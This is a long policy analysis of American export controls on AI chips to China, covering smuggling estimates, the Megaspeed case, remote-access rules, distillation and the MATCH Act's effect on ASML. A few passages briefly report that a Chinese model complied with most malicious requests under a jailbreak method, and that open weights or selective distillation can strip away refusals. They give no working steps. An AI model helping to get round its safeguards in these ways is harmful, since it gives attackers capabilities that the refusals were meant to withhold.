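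Public details of companies' training runs support this. Training a model takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each word or word fragment in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, activates 37 billion parameters for each fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K2, a leading Chinese model released in July 2025, took about 3.0 × 10²⁴. Meta, an American company, used more than ten times as much in 2024 for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Allen adds that the cost of about $5 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final run, not the hundreds of experiments, so Chinese developers need much more compute than their best-known figures imply.

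But a small training run may have causes other than the controls. Chan gives two, the weakness of Chinese chips and a shortage of capital. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they would probably have bought far fewer chips than those two even in an open market. Chinese chips, however, are weak partly because of the controls on machines and memory. David Feith, a former American official, told Congress that US and allied controls deserve significant credit for China's falling further behind in chips (Feith).

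Critics reply that the embargo is creating a Chinese chip industry that will make it ineffective. Nvidia's Huang argues that the restrictions help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia would gain from more sales, but the argument has some merit. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in 2025, after Washington tightened the rules on the H20 chip and Nvidia's official exports paused. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools, partly to copy them, and has set up a company to make its own.

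Software may matter as much as factories. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that Chinese developers have preferred to train on Nvidia chips because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. A team that cannot get Nvidia chips has to find and fix those faults, which makes Huawei's chips more useful to the next team.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, answers that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's compute without displacing Huawei's. It also expects the Chinese government to keep buying domestic chips and restricting foreign ones whatever the US government does. China's slow and partial acceptance of the H200 supports that expectation.

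Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls have probably reduced the compute that Chinese developers have now, and Epoch's forecasts suggest that this reduction will last until at least 2030. They have probably also brought forward the date when China will no longer need foreign chips. Amodei's plan for an extra year or two of safety research depends mostly on the reduction in compute, but a slowdown lasting decades would have to continue after China stopped needing foreign chips.

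### Separating the controls from industrial policy

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and announced ambitious targets for domestic production in 2015. It started a third fund, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), in May 2024. Some of this spending would have happened without the 2022 controls. But the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, so part of China's policy before 2022 was a response to American pressure.

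After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and then its H200 to China, private Chinese companies wanted to buy them, but their government limited how many they could import. This shows that Chinese industrial policy now works without an American ban. The policy might still have been weaker if there had never been a ban, because a government that has lost its supply once has good reason to expect to lose it again.

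Comparing goods that the controls cover with similar goods they do not cover would give better evidence. Suppose Chinese firms' share of their home market had risen since 2022 from 10 to 30 per cent for restricted chipmaking tools and from 20 to 30 per cent for unrestricted ones. If both shares had been growing at the same pace before 2022, the controls would explain about half of the 20-point rise in restricted tools. This method would understate the controls' effect if factories switched to Chinese suppliers of unrestricted tools because they feared those tools would be restricted next.

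Purchase records from private companies would also help, but few are public. ByteDance and Alibaba care about cost and performance, and their orders in the months before and after each American rule would show how far they moved to Huawei before the Chinese government told them to. Without those records, the safest conclusion is that the controls sped up an existing policy by an amount nobody has measured well.

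### Less compute is not the same as more safety

The controls do not govern how a Chinese developer tests a model, reports an incident or decides whether to release its weights, so a company faces the same limits whether or not it does any of this well. The January 2026 rule requires independent laboratories to test the chips, but it does not require anyone to test the models trained on them. The closest it comes to a safety measure is its requirement to screen remote users. Kessler defended the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security).

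The one change the United States offered in the 2022 rules was to replace its controls with those of an international export-control regime if such a regime adopted controls on the same technology. The offer was directed at allies, and China had no way to meet its condition.

The delay gives others time to prepare for dangerous Chinese models, but the embargo can make a later agreement harder to enforce. It gives Chinese engineers a reason to learn to do without the large data centres that inspectors could most easily watch. Because Chinese companies publish much of this work, developers everywhere can use it. As China moves to Huawei's chips, the United States also loses the chance to require safety or tracking features in the chips that Chinese developers use.

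### Turning the controls into a bargain

Using the licensing system to support a bargain would require few legal changes. Exporters already have to certify facts about their customers, and the bureau could also require them to certify that a customer tests its models for agreed dangers, reports serious incidents and withholds the weights of models that fail the tests. China could comply with the first two conditions without giving up much.

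Choosing a reward is difficult. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so permission to buy them is worth little to Beijing. Better chips would be more attractive, but they would also reduce the American advantage more. The Institute for Progress estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. If China could freely buy the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's B300, the ratio would drop below four.

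A quota would give Washington a middle option. If the United States gave up 6 per cent of its new compute to China, China's supply would almost triple and the American advantage would still be about ten to one. That is a large reward for a modest loss, but a club that meant to slow down would lose more, because its lead would run out sooner. Such a club should ask China for a slowdown in return, as well as tests and incident reports.

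Beijing would also have to believe that the chips would keep coming. Within 20 months, Washington banned the H20, allowed it, offered the H200 and then tightened the rules on remote access. Congress may be less willing to trade than the president. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, quotes the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, on advanced chips going to China: "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, agreed that the Chinese military must not get American AI technology. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China, and another bill would make allies match the American controls on machines.

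The two governments have begun to agree on safety without mentioning chips. At their meeting in November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement was unrelated to the competition between the two countries. If China will accept some rules without getting chips in return, the United States would do better to offer chips only in exchange for concessions that China is more reluctant to make, such as limits on open-weight release or frontier training.

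Washington could also let data centres in a third country rent computing power to Chinese developers for as long as they kept to the terms, instead of selling them chips. It cannot take back a chip that is already in Shanghai, and its experience with Chinese missile exports in the 1990s is a reason not to ease controls in return for promises alone. China already requires its companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, so it might not object to the location.

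## Ways round the chip barrier: smuggling, rented computing and copied models

Chinese developers can use American technology that the United States will not sell them. Smugglers bring banned chips into China, and data centres in other countries rent Chinese developers access to them. Developers can also distil American models, which copies some of their abilities without the computing power that went into them. These methods shorten the delay that chip controls cause. Chinese technology would also reach the members of an allied club, because anyone in a member country can download a Chinese open-weight model, whatever rules the members' own developers obey.

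### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggling is secret, so researchers estimate its scale from the cases that have come to light. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

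Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China. For the first, Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then subtracted false allegations and chips that never reached China, and added an allowance for undetected smuggling. This allowance is the main source of uncertainty, because Epoch AI thinks that between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggling has been detected, and the lower rate would give a total eight times larger than the higher one. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the volume each one probably sells.

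| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | to the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | to the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
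| Epoch AI, combined | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are less independent than they look. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS.

Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on anyone getting caught. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics rarely match exactly, but bookkeeping differences don't easily explain a sixfold gap. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth only about $13.4 million in total, so they show that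 the routes exist but reveal little about how much is smuggled along them.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but they would be about a third of the computing power inside China. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, and from Nvidia's point of view that is about right.

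### Megaspeed

About half of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions comes from one case involving servers made by the American company Supermicro, and almost two fifths comes from another involving chips that a Singapore company, Megaspeed, seemed to have lost.

Megaspeed rents out computing power. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, and rented servers in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Renting out the servers was generally legal, but US officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent some of the chips to China, which would have been illegal.

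When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. After visiting more warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but it has not said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and in November 2026 it said it was looking into its own export practices, according to AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). If Nvidia's later statement is right, Epoch AI's list of known cases shrinks to about 170,000 H100-equivalents, and its estimate of the total should fall too.

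The American investigation was slow. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Officials from the United States and Singapore inspected the company the same month. But the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that the company was or would become involved in diversion, which falls well short of proof. Tang reports that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government that wants good relations with a rival has a reason to enforce its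 embargo gently, and a club's other members could do little about it.

Singapore says it prosecutes fraud but does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police therefore investigated whether anyone had made false declarations about where the servers were going. They found insufficient evidence of this against Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, but are still investigating the company and six other people. An exporter who declared a shipment truthfully could presumably break American law without breaking Singapore's. Japan and Norway, by contrast, had agreed to the CoCom rules that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg broke.

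Sellers could have noticed some of the warning signs. In the Supermicro case, a company in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald points out that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. Inside China, banned servers can pass through even more unlikely owners. According to Chinese financing documents, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

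### Why renting was legal

American export controls apply when someone ships goods abroad or transfers software or technology. A customer who rents a computer in another country receives only the results of its calculations. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the controls did not cover computing power supplied over a network. It repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not have imported, as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

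The bureau issued its 2009 opinion long before anyone trained large language models, but by 2026 a lot of China's AI computing depended on it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), mostly domestic chips and rented computing. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

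Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, in Chinese models. A developer might have smuggled these banned chips or rented them abroad. The difference matters to the United States because it can press a data-centre owner in Malaysia to end a rental contract, but it has no leverage over someone running a smuggled server in Shenzhen.

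### What the November 2026 rule changed

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting large rentals of computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers later. Officials decide applications case by case.

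To comply, chip exporters and data centres have to find out who their customers are and whether any are Chinese-owned, even indirectly. This may be difficult. Megaspeed, for example, belongs to another Singapore company, Swiftdata, and C4ADS could say only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the processing score used in the earlier controls, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 220 B300s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H200s would take about four months to repeat the training run of DeepSeek's V3. The rule therefore leaves room for experiments and small products, but training a frontier model takes far more computing than it allows. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. The rule exempts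 recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies may still send chips to their own data centres there without a licence if the exporters file monthly reports. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The threat may persuade governments such as Singapore's to police a rule they had no part in making. Those governments will also notice that the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

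According to its text, the rule took effect when it was published in the *Federal Register* on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, and otherwise "face future export restrictions". In early December 2026, these large existing rentals could therefore continue, and it was too early to know how many the bureau would license. News reports disagree about the timing. Tang wrote that the rule took effect immediately, while CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) said that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences.

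### Copying a model through its answers

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model by sending it a great many questions, in breach of the competitor's terms of use.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Three American security agencies made similar accusations in September, and China rejected them. An AI company can see which accounts send suspicious questions but not what happens to the answers, so outsiders can do little to check how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying.

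If each of those 16 million exchanges had 2,000 words or word fragments, they would total 32 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Even this small amount could be valuable, because developers use worked examples from a strong model late in training to teach skills such as coding and reasoning. A developer still needs enough chips to train the underlying model and run the result. Distillation helps developers get more out of scarce chips, and the chip controls increase the incentive to do it.

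Copying can also weaken safeguards. The developer chooses which answers to train on, so it can keep the teacher's coding skill and leave out the examples in which the teacher refused to help with an attack.

### Chinese models in member countries

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so their average lag of seven months behind the American frontier is a reasonable guide to how soon anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

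Many of the people who download these models live in countries that might join a club. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that in the year to August 2025 Chinese developers' new models had about 17 per cent of downloads, slightly more than American developers' models. In October 2025 the chief executive of Airbnb, an American company, said its customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to China or needing a Chinese company's permission.

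The safeguards on some of these models have done badly in tests. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result, and newer Chinese models may do better. Better safeguards would be of limited help because a user with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

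Criminals already use open models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. It said the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The resold access shows that attackers also get round the controls on closed models, and the centre did not blame Chinese models in particular. It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. So far, defenders can cope with what open models add. They might not cope with a model that could find serious new flaws by itself, or help an amateur make a pathogen, which could not be countered with anything like a software update.

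### What the remedies would stop

According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), American policymakers are increasingly interested in checking where chips are, and one of the bills before the Senate would have the Commerce Department track them. One method is for a server at a known address to send the chip a message and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets an answer within ten milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a prompt reply is good evidence that the chip has not moved to China. If no reply comes, something is wrong, but somebody still has to visit the building to find out what.

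| Remedy | What it would stop | What it would miss | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on chips | moving new chips to China unnoticed | rentals, Chinese chips and most chips already smuggled | chip designers, owners and host governments |
| Customer checks by data centres | large Chinese rentals | small rentals and chips inside China | data-centre companies and the countries where they and their owners register |
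| Customer checks by AI companies | some distillation | copying through resellers or from published answers | all the leading AI companies and firms that resell their models |
| Limits on using foreign models | use by governments and law-abiding companies | criminals and users in other countries | member governments, cloud companies and websites that host models |

Location checks could have quickly settled the argument over Megaspeed's 50,000 chips, if the chips had supported them. They would have shown nothing wrong with the servers it rented to Alibaba, so a club would need both kinds of check on computing power. Both depend on countries such as Malaysia, which are not obvious founding members. Malaysia's government says that it "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", and Tang reports that the government is investigating whether chips left the country again. A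 club would do well to offer such countries a secure supply of chips in return for their help, as *Chips for Peace* proposes, since threats alone give them a motive to ignore violations.

Checks on AI companies' customers work only if all the leading companies make them, because someone trying to copy a model can switch to whichever one is easiest to access. The companies can do this without any foreign government's cooperation. But a company that sells to hundreds of millions of people will always have some customers it cannot identify, and strict checks would drive away honest customers.

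Limits on foreign models are the weakest of the four against misuse. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but Italians could still download the weights. A ban by all the members would affect banks and hospitals, whose use of a Chinese model is seldom dangerous, but would do little to stop a terrorist who had a copy on a hard drive. A narrower rule would make more sense, requiring cloud companies to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, before offering it to the public. That would make misuse less convenient and catch some careless deployments.

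### Delaying China and defeating a rule

If the checks worked perfectly, China would lose every smuggled and rented chip, or about half of its computing power. At the growth rate assumed earlier, that would put its developers about four months further behind. Losing only the smuggled chips would set them back less than two months, if Epoch AI's median is right and those chips are about a quarter of ChinaTalk's total. Real checks would catch only some of the chips, and Huawei would replace others. Even so, four months would lengthen an eight-month lead by half, so a club that meant to use its lead for a slowdown should take chip leaks seriously. Distillation also shortens the lead, but nobody has measured well by how much.

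A club's safety rules are still useful despite these leaks. If smuggled chips help a Chinese laboratory reach some capability in June instead of August, the members have two fewer months to prepare, but the rules still have the same effect on how carefully their own laboratories work.

A published model can make a rule useless, as in the earlier example of an open-weight model that helps with pathogens. Better enforcement of the chip controls might delay that model's release from the seventh month to the eleventh, and the members could use the extra time to screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile vaccines. The release can be prevented only if the developer withholds the weights, and only the Chinese government can require a developer in China to do that.

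## Which allies bear the cost: ASML, Japan and the MATCH Act

Export controls can delay Chinese AI only while every country with an important supplier enforces them, and enforcement costs some of those countries far more than others. In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to voting on the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The act would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines. If they did not, the United States would apply its own restrictions to their companies. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had announced a direct appeal to Congress over the bill.

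### Who loses sales and who picks them up

The big toolmakers all sell a lot to China. In the table, ASML's figures come from TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* and the others come from the companies' annual accounts, which cover different years.

| Company | Period | China's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | 2025 | 33% |
| ASML (Netherlands) | 2026, forecast | about 20% |
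| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | year to March 2025 | about 40% |
| Lam Research (United States) | year to June 2025 | 34% |
| KLA (United States) | year to June 2025 | 33% |
| Applied Materials (United States) | year to October 2025 | 30% |
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 2024 | between a fifth and a quarter |

Samsung's accounts do not separate its memory sales in China from its sales of phones and other goods there.

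ASML's Chinese share is falling mostly because the company is selling much more elsewhere. It sold China about €10.8 billion of machines and services in 2025. In October it forecast total sales of €44–45 billion for 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高*). A fifth of that would still be about €9 billion.

The cost and effect of a ban depend on who else keeps selling. Suppose Chinese factories spend $10 billion a year on one kind of tool, half with an American firm and half with a Japanese one. If only the American firm has to stop selling to China, it loses $5 billion. If the Japanese firm picks up $4 billion of that, China goes without only $1 billion of tools. The Japanese firm now has $9 billion of Chinese sales to lose, so its government has more reason to stay out of the ban than it did before the Americans acted.

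American officials call this backfilling. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export control bureau, told Congress that other countries must not undermine American controls by backfilling. He threatened to act alone if the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate, according to *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025).

No American company makes lithography machines, so a ban on selling them to China costs American firms little beyond some sales of parts to ASML, while the Netherlands loses Chinese sales of one of its largest exports. Japan's Nikon has supplied China with some machines of the same kind, according to Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China*. It could therefore take some of ASML's business if Japan did not join the ban.

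Memory makers outside China could even gain from the controls. If the Chinese firms CXMT and YMTC cannot buy enough tools to expand, Samsung, SK Hynix and the American firm Micron will face less competition.

### What the act requires

The bill's main target is immersion lithography, in which a DUV machine shines light through a thin layer of water to print finer lines. The Senate text introduced in April, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), also covers other tools that China cannot make well enough, or cannot make enough of to meet 75 per cent of demand.

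Under the MATCH Act, companies could not sell covered tools to anyone in China or service them there, except at existing foreign-owned factories. Servicing means almost any help with a machine, including repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. A stricter rule would bar suppliers from sending anything subject to American export law to advanced Chinese chip factories or to any facility of Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT or YMTC.

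American officials would have 60 days after enactment to list the tools and factories the law covers. After 90 days they would brief Congress on their negotiations and on incentives they might offer allies. By the 150th day, they would have to certify for each supplier country either that it had matched the controls or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's companies. Officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a government that was already taking concrete steps. A law signed in late December 2026 would give allies until late May 2027, or late August with the postponement.

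American export rules often exempt a foreign product if only a small part of its value is American. The Senate text of the MATCH Act would extend controls to a foreign tool with any American content, or with a chip that American technology had presumably helped to make. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so ASML could not avoid the controls by replacing its American parts. In December 2024 the United States exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment from a similar rule because both countries had controls of their own. Under the act, they would keep such an exemption only if they matched American rules, and would lose it if they later weakened their own.

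### From a bill in April to the defence act

Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. An amendment then removed its blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in memory chips at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. By July, its supporters wanted to add it and two other export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law on military policy (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of that act that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October.

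On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had also softened the servicing rule from an outright ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China. The act was not yet law as of 5 December, but it looked likely to pass because Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century.

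### The case for one set of rules

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that China buys from whichever ally has the loosest rules. American toolmakers are barred from supplying advanced Chinese factories, but allied firms still sell them important tools and send engineers to maintain them. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) calls this "Allied Asymmetry". The Office of Representative Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* adds that a deadline gives American diplomats leverage.

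FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, argues that foreign governments can control DUV machines more easily than anything else in China's AI supply chain. China's purchases support this argument. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese factories have had to do without EUV machines since 2019. They bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and probably have more than 300 running.

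Stopping new sales now would have a delayed effect, because CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. But IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. The United States had already asked the Dutch to stop this servicing in April 2024, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). The late change to the servicing rule could therefore matter more than anything else in the act. The act could damage Huawei's chip supply within two years if American officials refuse most servicing requests, but the effect on China will be much smaller if they approve most of them.

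### What ASML could lose

Estimates of ASML's loss vary because they assume different bans.

| Estimated loss | Whose estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1–1.5 billion | the figure usually cited | servicing in China |
| about 10% of revenue in 2028 | JPMorgan | the effect of the MATCH Act |
| 14–15% of revenue | Bank of America | a full ban on immersion machines and servicing |
| up to $9 billion | unnamed critics of the bill | all Chinese sales at risk |

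The $9 billion figure is hard to check because it comes from IO+'s summary of an article in the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. It is close to ASML's total expected sales to China this year, so it is best read as an upper limit. *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* credits the 14–15 per cent figure to Bank of America, although IO+ later attributed it to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen.

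JPMorgan's estimate is for 2028 and includes a 12 per cent fall in earnings per share (Nieuws.nl (2026), *Analisten*). In JPMorgan's worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its income from servicing immersion machines in China and about a third of Chinese demand for less advanced equipment (Pascoe (2026), *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*).

ASML could probably sell some of the machines elsewhere. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said customers generally expected chip supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028. ASML had planned to raise its capacity for immersion machines by about 30 per cent in 2027 but already expected that to be too little. A ban on new sales would cost the company less now than in an ordinary year, though other customers could not replace its income from machines already in China.

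### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government objects most to the extraterritorial controls. Its foreign ministry said that each country should set its own export rules and that cross-border measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against the bill in Washington in June. In November he told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The government would rather decide licences case by case.

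Softening the servicing rule does not answer this objection, because a Dutch company would still need permission from American officials to send a Dutch engineer to service a machine it had built in the Netherlands.

Dutch politicians also argue that the bill would weaken the technological lead it is meant to protect. ASML funds its research from its sales, and in 2025 it spent about €4.7 billion, or a seventh of its revenue, on research. At that proportion, if it lost a tenth of this year's revenue, it would spend about €640 million less than it otherwise would. That is a substantial amount, but ASML expects its revenue to grow by about 36 per cent this year, so its research budget could still rise. The argument would be stronger if the AI boom ended and ASML needed its Chinese customers again.

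Faster Chinese substitution is a more serious worry. Dassen said in October that the act would speed up the development of competing Chinese machines (Zhang (2026), *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). That same week Fouquet said Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and lacked motivation (Caixin (2026), *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单*). Both men want to keep selling, but their remarks are consistent. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with a worse domestic machine and help its maker improve it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market anyway. If Moolenaar is right, the ban costs ASML some years of sales that it would eventually have lost, and the faster substitution has to be weighed against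 the delay gained in the meantime.

The Dutch also complain that Washington lets Nvidia sell AI chips to China, and takes a quarter of the proceeds, while asking ASML to give up its sales there. The complaint is fair, because an H200 adds to China's computing power immediately, whereas a lithography machine does so only after a factory has installed it and learned to use it well. The defence act would partly address the complaint, because another of the three bills would ban sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. But American law would still allow H200 sales.

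In early December the trade committee of the Dutch lower house took the unusual step of writing to Congress. Its letter warned that the MATCH Act replaces partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) describes the Netherlands and France as joining forces against it. The Dutch had less support in 2023. According to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, the largest EU countries were then more worried about their car industries, and the United States brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations over ASML.

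### Japan and South Korea

Japan has two exposed companies, Tokyo Electron and Nikon, and faces the same 150-day deadline as the Netherlands. It has generally tried to align with the United States without openly targeting China. When it announced its equipment controls in 2023, its trade minister said they were not aimed at any particular country. Japan relies on American forces to deter China, which gives it a strong reason to go along with the United States. But it depends on Chinese minerals, and Toyota reportedly warned the Japanese government in 2024 that China might cut off supplies if Japan tightened its controls further.

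The MATCH Act would at least protect Tokyo Electron from losing business to its American competitors, because the act would apply the same ban to covered American tools. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC would gain instead.

South Korea has mainly wanted to keep its companies' factories in China running. Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a large share of its ordinary memory in Wuxi. Both need foreign tools and spare parts. In 2025 the United States replaced their open-ended permission to import American tools with one-year licences. The Senate text exempts existing foreign-owned factories from its countrywide ban, so South Korea has less reason than the Netherlands to fight it. But South Korea could itself face the 150-day deadline, because Korean firms also make some chipmaking tools.

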